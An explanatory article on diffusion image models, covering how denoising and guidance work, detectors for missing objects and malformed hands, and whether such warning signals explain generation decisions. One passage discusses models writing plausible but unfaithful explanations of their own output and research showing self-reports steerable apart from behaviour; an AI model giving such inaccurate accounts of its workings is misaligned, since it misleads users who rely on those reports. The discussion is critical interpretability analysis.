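# Self-monitoring signals in diffusion and other generative models, and whether they explain what the model generates

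## How a diffusion model turns a prompt into an image

A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it over many steps until an image, text or other output remains. In text-to-image systems such as Stable Diffusion and FLUX, a user types a prompt and the model turns noise into a picture that should match it. As it runs, the model produces internal quantities that track the generation's progress, such as how stable the forming picture is or how strongly the prompt is influencing it. Engineers use some of these quantities to catch bad images early. Whether people can also use them to explain why a picture came out as it did depends on what the model computes.

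In *Hallucination Early Detection in Diffusion Models*, Betti, Baraldi and colleagues (2026) gave Stable Diffusion 1.4 the prompt "A dog over a airplane and above a car" with different random starting points. One run produced all three objects, while another left out both the dog and the car. The wording of the prompt can't fully explain why the dog is missing, because the same wording produced a dog in the other run.

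A missing object of this kind is an omission, though some papers, including Betti and colleagues', call it a hallucination. Omissions are common. When the prompt named four objects, Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew all four only 26.96% of the time and Stable Diffusion 2 only 30.61%. Yet for 79.87% of the four-object prompts, at least one of 11 starting points gave a complete image. If every prompt were equally hard and every try independent, 11 tries at those rates would succeed about 97% of the time, so success clearly depends on the prompt as well as the starting point. Newer models also omit objects. Baek, Lew and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers*, report that FLUX.1-dev scored 0.81 on prompts with two objects, 0.44 with four and 0.18 with six, where 1 means every image was complete.

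### Adding noise and learning to remove it

Training starts from finished images and ruins them. In the recipe that Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out, and that later models adapt, the trainer takes a clean image $x_0$, draws random noise $e$ of the same size, and mixes the two:

$$x_t = \sqrt{a_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-a_t}\,e$$

Here $t$ is the noise level and $a_t$, which Ho and colleagues write as $\bar{\alpha}_t$, sets how much of the image remains. Near $t = 0$, $a_t$ is close to 1 and the image is almost unchanged. At the highest noise level, $t = 1{,}000$ in their experiments, $a_t$ is close to 0 and the result is almost entirely noise.

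The network receives $x_t$, $t$ and, in a text-to-image model, the caption. It outputs $\hat{e}$, its estimate of the noise. Training adjusts the network to shrink the squared difference between $\hat{e}$ and the true noise $e$. This is the only training objective, and it does not reward the network for planning a scene or recording what it has put where.

An estimate of the noise is also an estimate of the picture underneath. Rearranging the mixing equation gives the predicted clean image, the network's estimate at an intermediate step of what the finished image will be:

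$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-a_t}\,\hat{e}}{\sqrt{a_t}}$$

The predicted clean image takes almost no computation and lets an observer see something long before the final image is done, but it is easy to read too much into it. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) shows that the best possible noise estimate is an average over all the noise that could have produced the current state. The ideal predicted clean image is therefore also an average, over every clean image compatible with that state. Early on, a huge number of images are compatible, so the average is blurry. Ho and colleagues saw the effect in their samples, where large features appeared first and details last.

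In FLUX.1-dev, Baek and colleagues checked whether a requested object was visible in the predicted clean image and compared the result with the finished picture. The two agreed 40.9% of the time in the early steps, 96.5% in the middle steps and 100% in the late ones. Nothing has appeared in the predicted clean image at the start, so a dog missing then may still be in the finished picture, but a dog missing halfway through will very probably stay missing.

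The model starts with pure noise and removes it step by step. In each denoising step, the network estimates the noise in the current state, and a fixed rule called the sampler removes part of it, moving the state partway toward the predicted clean image. In Ho and colleagues' version, the sampler also adds a little fresh noise. Because the network makes a new estimate at each step, the predicted clean image changes along the way. The amount it changes over a chosen range of steps, called its trajectory variance, is one of the signals that researchers monitor.

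Many current models use a straight-line version of the same idea. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind Stable Diffusion 3, mixes image and noise as $x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,e$, with $t$ running from 0 to 1. The network estimates the velocity $v = e - x_0$, the direction from image to noise, and the predicted clean image is $x_t - t\,\hat{v}$. The number of steps varies widely. Baek and colleagues ran FLUX.1-dev for 30 steps, whereas *CRAFT* (2026) builds on FLUX.2-klein, a 9-billion-parameter model that its developers compressed to four steps, which leaves only four intermediate states to study.

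### How the prompt pulls on the image

Feeding the caption to the network turns out to be too weak a way of making the picture follow it. The usual remedy is classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced. During training they replaced the label with a blank for a random share of the examples; 10% and 20% worked about equally well. One network thereby learned to estimate noise both with and without a prompt. At generation time it runs twice per step, once each way, and the sampler uses

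$$\hat{e}_{\text{guided}} = \hat{e}_{\text{blank}} + s\,(\hat{e}_{\text{prompt}} - \hat{e}_{\text{blank}})$$

The difference in brackets is the text-conditional noise prediction. It measures how much the prompt changes the noise estimate at this step, for each value in the image. The user or developer sets the scale $s$. (Ho and Salimans write the formula with $w$, which equals $s - 1$.) With $s = 0$ the prompt has no effect, and with $s = 1$ the sampler uses the ordinary estimate with the prompt. Above 1, the sampler pushes the image further from the unprompted estimate than the prompted estimate would.

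One pixel is enough to see the arithmetic. Suppose the network estimates its noise as 0.2 without the prompt and 0.3 with it, and that $s = 3$. The prompt's pull is 0.1, and the guided estimate is 0.2 + 3 × 0.1 = 0.5, a value that lies outside the range of the two estimates it came from. Suppose also that the pixel currently stands at $x_t = 1.0$ and that $a_t = 0.64$, so that $\sqrt{a_t} = 0.8$ and $\sqrt{1-a_t} = 0.6$. The predicted clean value is then

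$$\frac{1.0 - 0.6 \times 0.5}{0.8} = 0.875$$

Without a prompt, the estimate for the same pixel would have been (1.0 − 0.6 × 0.2) / 0.8 = 1.1. The prompt has darkened it by 0.225 on a scale from −1 (black) to 1 (white), though raw estimates can fall outside that range. At $s = 1$ the prompt would have darkened the pixel by only 0.075, so two thirds of the shift comes from the guidance scale.

Stronger guidance makes individual images match their labels better but reduces the variety of the set. Ho and Salimans raised the guidance strength $s$ from 1 to 5 on small images from ImageNet, a standard photo collection sorted into classes. The Inception score, which is higher when a classifier can recognise the images with confidence, rose from about 54 to 260. The FID, a distance between generated and real images for which lower is better, worsened from 1.8 to about 26.

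The prompt's pull, which is the difference between the two noise estimates, affects the image directly because it is part of the sampler's formula. It is less settled whether the pull also reflects the model's estimate of how well the image fits the prompt. If both noise estimates were exact, their difference would point, up to a scaling factor, along the direction in which the probability of the prompt given the image changes fastest. But Ho and Salimans note that with real networks the difference is not, in general, the gradient of any classifier.

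### The parts of the network

A random number generator produces the starting noise, and the seed is the number that initializes the generator. Given the same model, prompt, settings and seed, a sampler that adds no further noise should produce the same image each time. Samplers that do add noise draw it from the same generator, so the seed determines that noise too.

Most text-to-image models denoise a compressed version of the image rather than its pixels. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, first trained an encoder that compresses an image into a much smaller grid of numbers, called a latent, and a decoder that turns the latent back into an image. All the noising and denoising happens on the latent, which saves a lot of computation, and the decoder runs once at the end. For these models, the equations above apply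 to the latent, and the predicted clean image is a predicted clean latent that has been decoded for viewing.

The network that Rombach and colleagues used to estimate the noise is a U-Net. It shrinks the grid in stages, then enlarges it again, with direct links between stages of equal size that carry fine detail across. The prompt enters through cross-attention. A separate text encoder first turns each word, or piece of a word, into a vector. For every position in the grid the U-Net computes a query vector, and for every word a key vector and a value vector. The match between query and key gives a score, and a function called softmax turns a position's scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

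$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values, and $d$ is the number of entries in each query vector. Each image position receives a weighted sum of the values. If a position's weight is 0.7 for "dog" and 0.1 for "car", it receives mostly the value vector for "dog". The weights for one word across the image form an attention map, which many researchers treat as a clue to where that word influenced the image.

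In cross-attention, information travels only from the words to the image. In the diffusion transformer, which has replaced the U-Net in most leading systems, it usually travels both ways. Esser and colleagues cut the latent grid into patches of 2 × 2, put the patches and the words into a single sequence, and let every element attend to every other, a method called joint attention. Words and patches keep separate weights, but they affect each other's vectors, so the vector for "dog" changes as the picture forms. *TIDE* (2026) notes that most state-of-the-art text-to-image models now have this design. However, *Methodologies for Diffusion Model Interpretability* (Lakhani, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 81 studies on interpreting diffusion models and found that the vast majority of the models studied were the older U-Nets.

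The same questions arise for text diffusion models and for models that combine text and image diffusion. A text diffusion model is a language model that refines a whole block of words over many denoising steps, whereas ordinary language models write one word at a time. *DualTSR* (2026) combines image and text diffusion in one transformer, which sharpens a blurred photograph of lettering while recovering the text.

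A unified multimodal model interprets and generates both text and images, and it often writes out reasoning before it generates an image. Some of these models produce an image one discrete piece at a time instead of denoising, so they have no predicted clean image to inspect.

### What counts as a decision

A generation decision, as used here, is a feature of the output that would have been different with another prompt, starting noise or internal state. Asking why there is no dog in an image treats the dog's absence as such a decision. The term doesn't imply deliberation, and it excludes features that don't depend on anything in the run, such as the image's rectangular shape.

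The starting noise is the easiest of the three to vary. Li, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Compositional Text-to-Image Generation with Reliable Random Seeds*, asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 for a given number of objects against various backgrounds. In one pair of seeds they chose as an illustration, seed 50 gave the right result in 14 of 16 images and seed 23 in only 3. Seed 50 tended to spread the objects out side by side, while seed 23 often squeezed them into tiny areas. The effect was smaller in a larger test, but still unlikely to be due to chance. Accuracy ranged from 28.3% to 41.0% across five seeds with 480 images each.

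In *The Crystal Ball Hypothesis in diffusion models*, Ban and Wang (2024) traced part of the effect to particular patches of the starting noise. When they cut these patches out of one starting noise and pasted them into another, objects appeared where the patches landed. This is a full counterfactual test because it changes only the patches and checks whether the objects follow.

Under this definition, one feature can have several explanations. The dog might have appeared if the seed had been different, if the user had asked for a dog alone, or if someone had changed the right numbers inside the network at step 10. All of these can be true of the same picture, so "why is there no dog?" has no single answer until the user says what to hold fixed.

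The network doesn't record its choices as it generates an image. Each pass outputs only a grid of noise estimates the same size as the input state. The sampler uses this grid to update the state, which then goes into the next pass. The queries, keys and other internal values disappear unless someone saves them. FLUX.1-dev has 1,368 attention heads, each of which computes its own set of attention weights. Generating one image in 30 steps therefore produces more than 41,000 sets, and none has a label showing, for example, that the model dropped a dog from the prompt at that point.

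Any account of the missing dog must therefore be reconstructed. Baek and colleagues did this for omissions in general. They saved the key vectors of object words during generation, labelled each finished picture by whether the object was there, and trained a simple classifier to predict the label from the vector. Using vectors from the best attention head, the classifier was right 91.0% of the time. The network contained the information, but the researchers supplied the categories "present" and "missing" and needed a second model to predict them from the vectors.

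## The difference between a warning signal and an explanation

The classifier that Baek and colleagues trained to detect missing objects is a good warning signal. Whether it also explains why an object is missing depends on what counts as an explanation, and researchers disagree on that.

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, found that papers used the word "interpretability" for several different ideas. Some meant transparency, where a person can step through the whole calculation, understand each part or understand the training procedure. Others meant post-hoc explanation, where someone supplies information afterwards, such as a written reason or a highlighted image, that may not show how the model works. Lipton advised defining the term before claiming that a model is interpretable. This advice still applies to diffusion models, since Lakhani and colleagues note that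 the field has no rigid, shared definition.

### Five tests

A signal must pass five tests to count as an explanation rather than a warning. These invented examples show that it can pass any four and fail the other. Each involves a picture that should contain a lemon but doesn't.

- **Accuracy:** the signal tracks the property it is supposed to measure. Suppose a display puts the strength of the word "lemon" at 0.5 and adds, correctly, that 1.0 would have produced a lemon instead of a bare table. The user turns the strength up and gets a lemon. But the display is faulty, and the true strength was 0.3.
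- **Causal relevance:** changing what the signal measures would change the output accordingly. Suppose one attention head gives "lemon" little weight whenever the table is going to be bare. A message about this is accurate, and it prompts the user to restart. Yet when an engineer raises the weight, the table stays bare, because the low weight was only a by-product of whatever removed the lemon.
- **Content:** the message states what the model produced and over what alternative. A gauge that reads "prompt strength: low" can be accurate, easy to understand and attached to a slider that changes the picture. It still doesn't mention a lemon.
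- **Readability:** the intended audience can understand the message. Suppose a program prints the exact change to several thousand internal values that would replace the bare table with a lemon, next to a button that applies the change. The button works, but the user learns nothing from the numbers.
- **Usefulness:** the message changes what its audience can do. "Different starting noise would have put a lemon where the second cup is" may be true and clear. If the service that made the picture has shut down, nobody can act on it.

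To test for causal relevance, the engineer must change the quantity inside the generator, because changing only the number on the display doesn't affect the output. *Chain-of-Image Generation* (Kim, Schlesinger and colleagues, 2025) uses readability and causal relevance in a related sense, as metrics for systems that build a picture in visible stages.

### Why this rather than that

The content test draws on research into how people explain things to each other. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveys more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. Its main finding is that people want to know why one thing happened instead of another. Miller calls the event that happened the fact and the expected alternative the foil. For example, "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" might mean why she opened it rather than leaving it closed, or why she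 opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning. "Because she was hot" answers only the first question, since being hot is an equally good reason to turn on the air conditioning.

A good answer therefore cites something that differs between fact and foil. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) takes this condition from the philosopher Peter Lipton and applies it to identifying birds. Someone who expected a magpie learns nothing from being told that the bird has a beak and feathers, because magpies have those too. They need to be told that a magpie has white colouring and a larger wingspan.

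According to Miller, Peter Lipton also argued that a fact and its foil need largely similar histories for the difference that matters to stand out. In a diffusion model, a picture from another seed may well contain the lemon, but its starting noise differs everywhere, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered. Ban and Wang got a much closer foil by pasting a few patches into otherwise unchanged noise.

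Contrastive explanations are easy to confuse with counterfactual ones. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) defines a contrastive explanation as one that clarifies the difference between two outcomes, and a counterfactual explanation as one that gives a minimal change to the input that would lead to a different outcome. The two are hard to tell apart when there are only two possible outcomes, such as lemon or no lemon. The difference is clearer if the model draws a lime, because the smallest change that removes the lime might produce an orange rather than a lemon.

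Miller also found that probabilities make weaker explanations than causes. For example, telling a user that Stable Diffusion 1.4 usually leaves out at least one object when asked for four doesn't explain why the lemon is missing from their picture.

### Four messages about a missing lemon

Suppose a user asks for a lemon, a cup, a clock and a dog, and the lemon doesn't appear. The user could receive any of four messages about the missing lemon.

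| Message | Accuracy | Causal relevance | Content | Readability | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk score: "80% risk of an incomplete picture" | Good, if someone has measured its error rate | None shown | Names no object | Good | Good, if restarting is an option |
| Heat map for the word "lemon" | Poor when the lemon is missing | Unknown without an intervention | Shows a location but no alternative | Looks easy, but invites misreading | Low |
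| Self-written sentence: "I left out the lemon because the table was crowded" | Unknown | Unknown | Good | Good | Depends on whether it is true |
| Tested statement: "Strengthening one internal signal for 'lemon' produces a lemon" | Good, if someone ran the test on this picture | Good | Good | Good in words | Good for anyone who can make the change |

HEaD+, Betti and colleagues' detector, is a real risk-score system, although it assesses each object separately and so could identify the lemon as missing. It is a separate network that receives the predicted clean image, the attention maps and the names of the objects. At step 25 of 50, it stopped 76.95% of the runs that were going to miss an object and let 93.40% of the good runs continue. But it doesn't explain why an object is missing. The lemon is missing at the end because it was already missing at step 25, but that doesn't explain why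 it was missing then.

Heat maps are least reliable when the model leaves out an object the user asked for, which is when users most need an explanation. In *Attend-and-Excite*, Chefer, Alaluf and colleagues (2023) examined the attention maps for a picture that should have contained a cat and a frog but had no frog. The map for "cat" marked the cat, while the map for "frog" highlighted irrelevant regions. They concluded that such maps are "misleading and inaccurate" as explanations in these cases.

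A unified multimodal model can write a sentence explaining its own output, and the strength of that sentence is that it sounds right. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process. They argue that people can't judge faithfulness by inspection, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so wouldn't need the explanation. They worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful, for example when a judge relies on one to understand a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and treats the pursuit of plausibility as an ethical issue. The stakes are lower when a model wrongly blames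 a crowded table for a missing lemon, but the user may still clear the table in the next prompt and get no lemon again.

*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) found that the internal directions that steer a language model's behaviour are largely separable from those that steer its self-reports. If image generators are similar, an engineer could change the model's sentence about the lemon without changing the picture. Such a self-report would lack the causal connection to internal states that *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) requires of introspection.

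An experiment directly supports the tested statement. Baek and colleagues collected 100 FLUX.1-dev pictures with missing objects and regenerated them while shifting the key vectors of the word for one missing object during the first 15 of 30 steps. The missing object appeared in 70% of cases, but in only 14% when they shifted words whose objects were already present, so the effect depends on which word is shifted. Because the shift failed in 30 of the 100 cases, nobody can assert the statement about a particular picture without running the test on it.

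### Why a reliable warning is not yet an explanation

The argument has three premises:

1. A warning is reliable if it tends to appear before bad pictures and not before good ones.
2. A signal can do this without influencing the picture, and without identifying anything that does.
3. An explanation of a generation decision must identify something that made the difference between the picture and the alternative.

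It follows that a warning can be perfectly reliable and still not be an explanation. (Some warnings might be explanations as well, but their reliability doesn't make them so.)

The first premise is a definition. Jacovi and Goldberg support the second with an invented case. A system highlights words in a text, supposedly to show which ones led to a model's answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is correct and random punctuation when the answer is wrong. Users trust the sensible-looking highlights more, so they make better decisions, even though the highlights don't reflect how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore warn against using people's performance as evidence of faithfulness.

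The third premise is more open to dispute. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) reports that the philosopher David-Hillel Ruben doubts whether causal explanations must be contrastive, and thinks older theories can handle the contrasts anyway. Other philosophers whom Miller cites hold that some why-questions have no foil and are answered by giving the unbroken chain of causes. Neither view would make the risk score an explanation, because both require causes and the score gives none. To reject the premise, one would have to accept explanations of the missing lemon that cite no cause.

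A more practical objection is that many users need only a calibrated warning and a remedy. A risk score is calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the runs scored at 80% turn out incomplete. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls well-calibrated uncertainty estimates "great explanation tools", and *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (2020) counts them as transparency if someone communicates them well.

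Evidence supports the objection. Betti and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion 1.4 prompts with five objects and let HEaD+ restart each run up to five times. The share of pictures with at least three of the objects rose from 50.74% to 65.03%, and the share with at least four rose from 11.68% to 19.53%. An illustrator with a deadline would find that improvement useful and might not care why the other runs failed.

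A well-calibrated monitor may still be unable to tell good runs from bad ones. Four-object runs on Stable Diffusion 1.4 fail 73% of the time, so a monitor that assigned each of them a 73% risk would be almost perfectly calibrated, even though it gave good and bad runs the same score.

The objection is right that the score is useful to the illustrator, but the score doesn't explain why an image fails. It is also less useful when restarting doesn't help. On about a fifth of four-object prompts, every seed that Betti and colleagues tried failed. A user with one of those prompts would restart repeatedly, and the score wouldn't show what else to change. An engineer who wants to repair the model needs to know what to change even when restarting works.

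Supporters of uncertainty estimates see explanation as something additional. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* lists "Due to which factor was the model uncertain?" as a further question, and *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* points to CLUE, a method for finding the input features responsible for a model's uncertainty. Some participants in the discussions behind *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (2020) described uncertainty as complementary to an explanation. For instance, a clinician could use both the model's confidence in a diagnosis and its reasons for it.

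### Signals that steer the picture

Some signals are only read out, so computing and displaying them doesn't change the picture. Others are fed back, which means the system uses them to alter the generation while it runs. The text-conditional noise prediction is always fed back because it is part of the sampler's formula. HEaD+ is a borderline case because its output can end a run but never changes the picture within one.

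Researchers can turn a read-out signal into a fed-back one. Chefer and colleagues did this with attention maps. For each object word $s$, they took the attention map $A^s$, smoothed it, and computed

$$L = \max_s\left(1 - \max A^s\right)$$

The loss $L$ is large when at least one object word has no high attention value anywhere in the picture. During the first half of the denoising steps, the method shifts the latent $z$ to reduce the loss, $z' = z - \alpha\nabla_z L$, where $\alpha$ sets the size of the shift. It smooths the attention values because a single region can have a high value when the model has drawn only something like an animal's silhouette. In a study with 65 respondents, people preferred the resulting pictures to those of three other methods, including plain Stable Diffusion, in between 77% and 91% of responses.

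In *Delta-K*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) also began with a read-out, using attention statistics from the second denoising step of Stable Diffusion 3.5 to predict omissions with an AUC of about 0.78 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). They then generated a quick preview, had a vision-language model list the missing objects, and computed how the key inputs changed when they masked those words in the prompt. Adding this difference back during the first 10 steps helped more than repeating the missing word in the prompt.

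When researchers feed a signal back into a model, it affects the output by construction. This doesn't show that the signal played the same role in the original model, or that the researchers' label for it is right. One way to check is to feed in altered versions of the signal. For a text diffusion model, *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion* (2026) describes three controls for reliability signals: a delayed version with the right values at the wrong time, a clipped version without its full range, and a random version unrelated to the sample.

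Baek and colleagues ran a similar check on FLUX.1-dev. With four objects, their shift raised the score from 0.44 to 0.64. A shift in a random direction raised it to 0.53, so nearly half of the gain didn't depend on the direction they had identified. A shift in the opposite direction cut the score to 0.15, which is much better evidence that the direction matters.

Surprisingly, the shift adds objects, even though it moves a word's key vectors towards the values typical of *missing* objects. Baek and colleagues interpret this as a stronger omission signal pushing the network to draw the object, much as a low reading on a thermostat turns on the heating. The classifier's accuracy could not have revealed this, because a signal that causes omissions and one that counteracts them could predict omissions equally well.

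The signal is still hard to interpret. It consists of shifts to key vectors in 300 attention heads, a pattern the researchers call the "omission signal". Applying it sometimes produces extra copies of an object. An engineer can use it to restore the missing lemon without learning from the vectors why the model omitted it.

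## Instability and uncertainty during denoising

Baek and colleagues' omission signal works only for a named object, but other self-monitoring signals don't require naming one. They measure how much the predicted clean image changes from step to step, or how much it would change if the noise were slightly different. High values tend to occur with malformed images, such as hands with six fingers. A dataset small enough to analyze by hand helps explain why.

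### When a choice settles

Suppose the training data contain only two values, +1 and −1, in equal numbers, like a pixel that is always white or black. The trainer adds noise with the same mixing equation as before. For any noisy state $x_t$, Bayes' rule gives the probability that it came from +1, and averaging the two values by their probabilities gives the ideal predicted clean value:

$$\hat{x}_0 = \tanh\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{a_t}\,x_t}{1-a_t}\right)$$

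The function tanh rises from −1 to +1, passing through 0. For the state $x_t = 0.2$ early in a run, at $a_t = 0.1$, the predicted clean value is about 0.07, which corresponds to a 54% chance of +1. Late in a run, at $a_t = 0.9$, the same state gives about 0.96, or a 98% chance. The early value of 0.07 is an average of black and white, so it looks mid-grey even though no training example is grey.

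Adding noise to a finished +1 up to some level, then denoising it again with a sampler that adds fresh noise, can show when the choice settles. With ideal estimates, the result is +1 again 55% of the time when denoising restarts from $a_t = 0.1$, 78% from $a_t = 0.5$ and 99.8% from $a_t = 0.9$.

If the sampler adds no noise, however, the state never crosses zero, because the estimate always has the same sign as the state. A state of 0.2 therefore ends at +1 whatever the noise level, and the sign of the starting noise determines the outcome. The predicted clean value can still suggest that the outcome is uncertain long after it has been fixed.

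Features that cover more of the picture settle earlier. If the two possible images differ in 10,000 pixels instead of one, the small amount of evidence in each noisy pixel adds up. The 78% point then comes at an $a_t$ of about 0.0001, when the state still looks like pure noise.

Li and Chen (2024), in *Critical windows*, turn this into a general theory. A critical window is a narrow range of noise levels in which some feature of the final image emerges. They treat the data as a mixture of groups and use the same procedure of adding and removing noise. If the starting picture is a brown cat, a little noise leads back to a brown cat, more noise leads to a cat of any colour, and a great deal leads to any picture at all. The sampler settles on "cat" in the middle range.

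The window's lower end is the noise level at which brown cats become hard to tell from cats in general, and its upper end is the level at which cats begin to overlap with everything else. Li and Chen prove that the lower end depends mainly on the logarithm of the largest distance between brown cats and other cats, and the upper end on the logarithm of the smallest distance between cats and non-cats. A feature therefore has a clear window if the images that share it are closer to each other than to the rest. When groups nest inside larger groups, the sampler narrows the image down in separate steps, starting with the broadest group.

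The proof assumes perfect noise estimates, so it describes an ideal sampler rather than a trained network. A later paper, *Blink of an eye* (2025), extends the theory to models that write one word at a time. It also shows that for two round clusters of data, the width of the window doesn't depend on the number of dimensions. Similarly, in the 10,000-pixel example, the window moves to noisier states but doesn't get wider on a logarithmic scale.

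### Samples that land between the alternatives

As the noise falls, the ideal estimate becomes almost a step function of $x_t$. At $a_t = 0.99$, it rises from −0.76 to +0.76 as $x_t$ goes from −0.01 to +0.01. Such steep functions are hard for neural networks to learn, and the networks produce smoother ones.

If a network's curve at this noise level is a tenth as steep as it should be, its estimate at $x_t = 0.02$ is 0.20 instead of the ideal 0.96. The sampler then moves the state towards 0.20, a value that is not in the training data.

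Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, found this failure in trained models. A mode is a cluster of similar training examples, and mode interpolation means generating something between two of them. The result is an out-of-distribution hallucination, a sample that lies outside anything the training distribution contains. If $q(x)$ is the probability density of real data, the hallucinations are the samples in the set

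$$H_\epsilon = \{x : q(x) \le \epsilon\}$$

where $\epsilon$ is zero or vanishingly small. An omission doesn't usually belong to this set. A picture without the requested dog may be a perfectly ordinary picture.

Their simplest dataset had three narrow clusters of numbers, centred on 1, 2 and 3. They trained a diffusion model on 50,000 points and drew 100 million samples, some of which landed in the gaps between clusters. These samples became rarer with more training data, more denoising steps and a wider gap. When they replaced the network with the exact formula for the same data, the samples in the gaps disappeared. This is good causal evidence that the network's smoothing produced them.

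The evidence is less direct for images. Each training picture in the Simple Shapes dataset had at most one triangle, one square and one pentagon, yet around 5% of the generated pictures contained two of the same shape. The network's internal representations of pictures with two squares fell between those of pictures with a square at the top and those of pictures with a square at the bottom. A second model, trained on 5,000 photographs of hands, produced some hands with missing fingers and others with six to eight fingers. Nobody has an exact formula for photographs of hands, so the decisive replacement test can't be run on them, and Aithal and colleagues argue partly by analogy with the two squares.

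A sample that lands between modes isn't always a mistake. *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* (2025) notes that people can deliberately guide a diffusion model to blend attributes that never occur together in its training data.

### Trajectory variance

Near a steep boundary, a small movement of the state changes the estimate a lot. The predicted clean value should therefore keep changing in runs that end between modes. Aithal and colleagues saw this in their number datasets, where good samples stabilised in the last 20 steps and hallucinated ones didn't. They turned the observation into a score:

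$$V = \frac{(p_1 - \bar{p})^2 + (p_2 - \bar{p})^2 + \cdots + (p_n - \bar{p})^2}{n - 1}$$

Here $p_1$ to $p_n$ are the predicted clean images at $n$ successive steps, and $\bar{p}$ is their average. If four late predictions for a pixel are 0.9, 0.95, 1.0 and 0.95, the score is about 0.0017. If they are 0.1, 0.5, −0.2 and 0.4, it is 0.1, about 60 times higher. The sampler already computes the predictions, so the score adds almost no computation.

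A user who discards every sample above a chosen threshold gets these results:

| Dataset | Hallucinations removed | Good samples kept |
|---|---|---|
| Three clusters of numbers | 95% | 98% |
| 25 clusters on a two-dimensional grid | 96% | 95% |
| Simple Shapes | 95% | 95% |
| Hands | 80% | 81% |

At these rates, many of the images the filter discards will be good ones if hallucinations are rare. If 5% of 7,500 Simple Shapes pictures are faulty, the filter catches about 356 of the 375 faulty ones but also discards about 356 good ones, so half of the discarded pictures are fine. In the test on hands, which used 40 malformed and 88 normal images, about a third of the discarded images would be normal.

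Someone also has to choose the range of steps for each dataset. For the numbers, Aithal and colleagues used the last 15 or 20 steps. For Simple Shapes, they used steps 850 to 700 of 1,000, counting down, because the picture had largely stabilised by step 700. The sampler does nothing with the score, even though they write that diffusion models "know when they hallucinate". Someone has to save the predictions and set the threshold.

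The filter is useful when researchers train each new model on the output of the last, which makes hallucinations more common with each generation. Aithal and colleagues discarded high-variance samples before each round of training, and this limited hallucinations more than discarding samples at random did.

### Rival measures of instability

Trajectory variance measures instability over time, but two other groups looked for instability in the neighbourhood of a sample. *RODS* (Tian, Jin and colleagues, 2025) probes the area around the current state at each denoising step. If the denoising direction changes sharply within a small radius, the method treats the step as risky and adjusts it. The paper reports detecting over 70% of hallucinated samples and correcting more than 25%.

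Sobieski, Tivnan and colleagues (2026), in *Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models*, compared trajectory variance with two other measures on 128 generated hands that people had labelled. For the first of these, they generated images from 32 slightly altered versions of each hand's starting noise and measured how much the results differed. This did slightly better than trajectory variance, even though they had chosen the range of steps where trajectory variance worked best. But it requires 32 extra generations per image.

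The second rival, local intrinsic dimension, did clearly better than both. It counts the independent ways in which the model could slightly vary the finished picture. To estimate it, they add a little noise $e$ to the picture and measure the network's error in estimating that noise:

$$\text{LID} \approx \mathbb{E}\,\|e - \hat{e}\|^2$$

This works because the network can't distinguish noise from a variation that it treats as possible in real pictures, so each such variation adds to the error. Malformed hands had higher values. Sobieski and colleagues conclude that the model has learned to vary hands in ways that real hands don't vary, such as in the number of fingers.

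They then tested whether this quantity plays a causal role by lowering it during generation. When a sample exceeded a threshold, they shifted its state during a few late steps in the direction that reduced the quantity. The share of malformed hands fell from 29.3% to 9.0%. Three competing methods, run from the same starting noise, left it between 25.8% and 29.7%, so not just any change to the run helps. The better of the two versions of RODS reached 25.8%, a reduction of only about 12%. On human faces, the new method cut the share of hallucinations from 8.2% to 4.2%, but on animal faces the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

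All of these models had learned one kind of picture. Sobieski and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion XL, a general text-to-image model, with a prompt that often produced bad hands, and had three people judge 64 images. The method lowered the share of hallucinations from 77.1% to 53.1%, compared with 67.5% for the better version of RODS. But no single setting worked for every picture. Sobieski and colleagues suggest that a normal hand in front of an intricate pattern might get the same score as a hand with an extra finger against a plain background, in which case a fixed threshold couldn't separate the two.

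DDIM, a sampler that adds no noise, hallucinates more than DDPM, which does add noise. *Why DDIM Hallucinates More Than DDPM* (2026) attributes the difference to runs that get stuck near the midpoint between two modes, where fresh noise can move them away. In the extreme case, a DDIM run on the two-value data that starts at exactly $x_t = 0$ stays there until the end, because the ideal estimate at that point is 0 at every noise level. An ideal run would almost never start at exactly zero, but a network that smooths the boundary widens the region where runs get stuck.

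Researchers have also applied trajectory variance to other kinds of generator. *When to Lock Attention* (2026) uses it for video. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) uses a similar measure for models that predict how a scene will change after an action. This measure averages the movement of the clean prediction over the second half of the steps.

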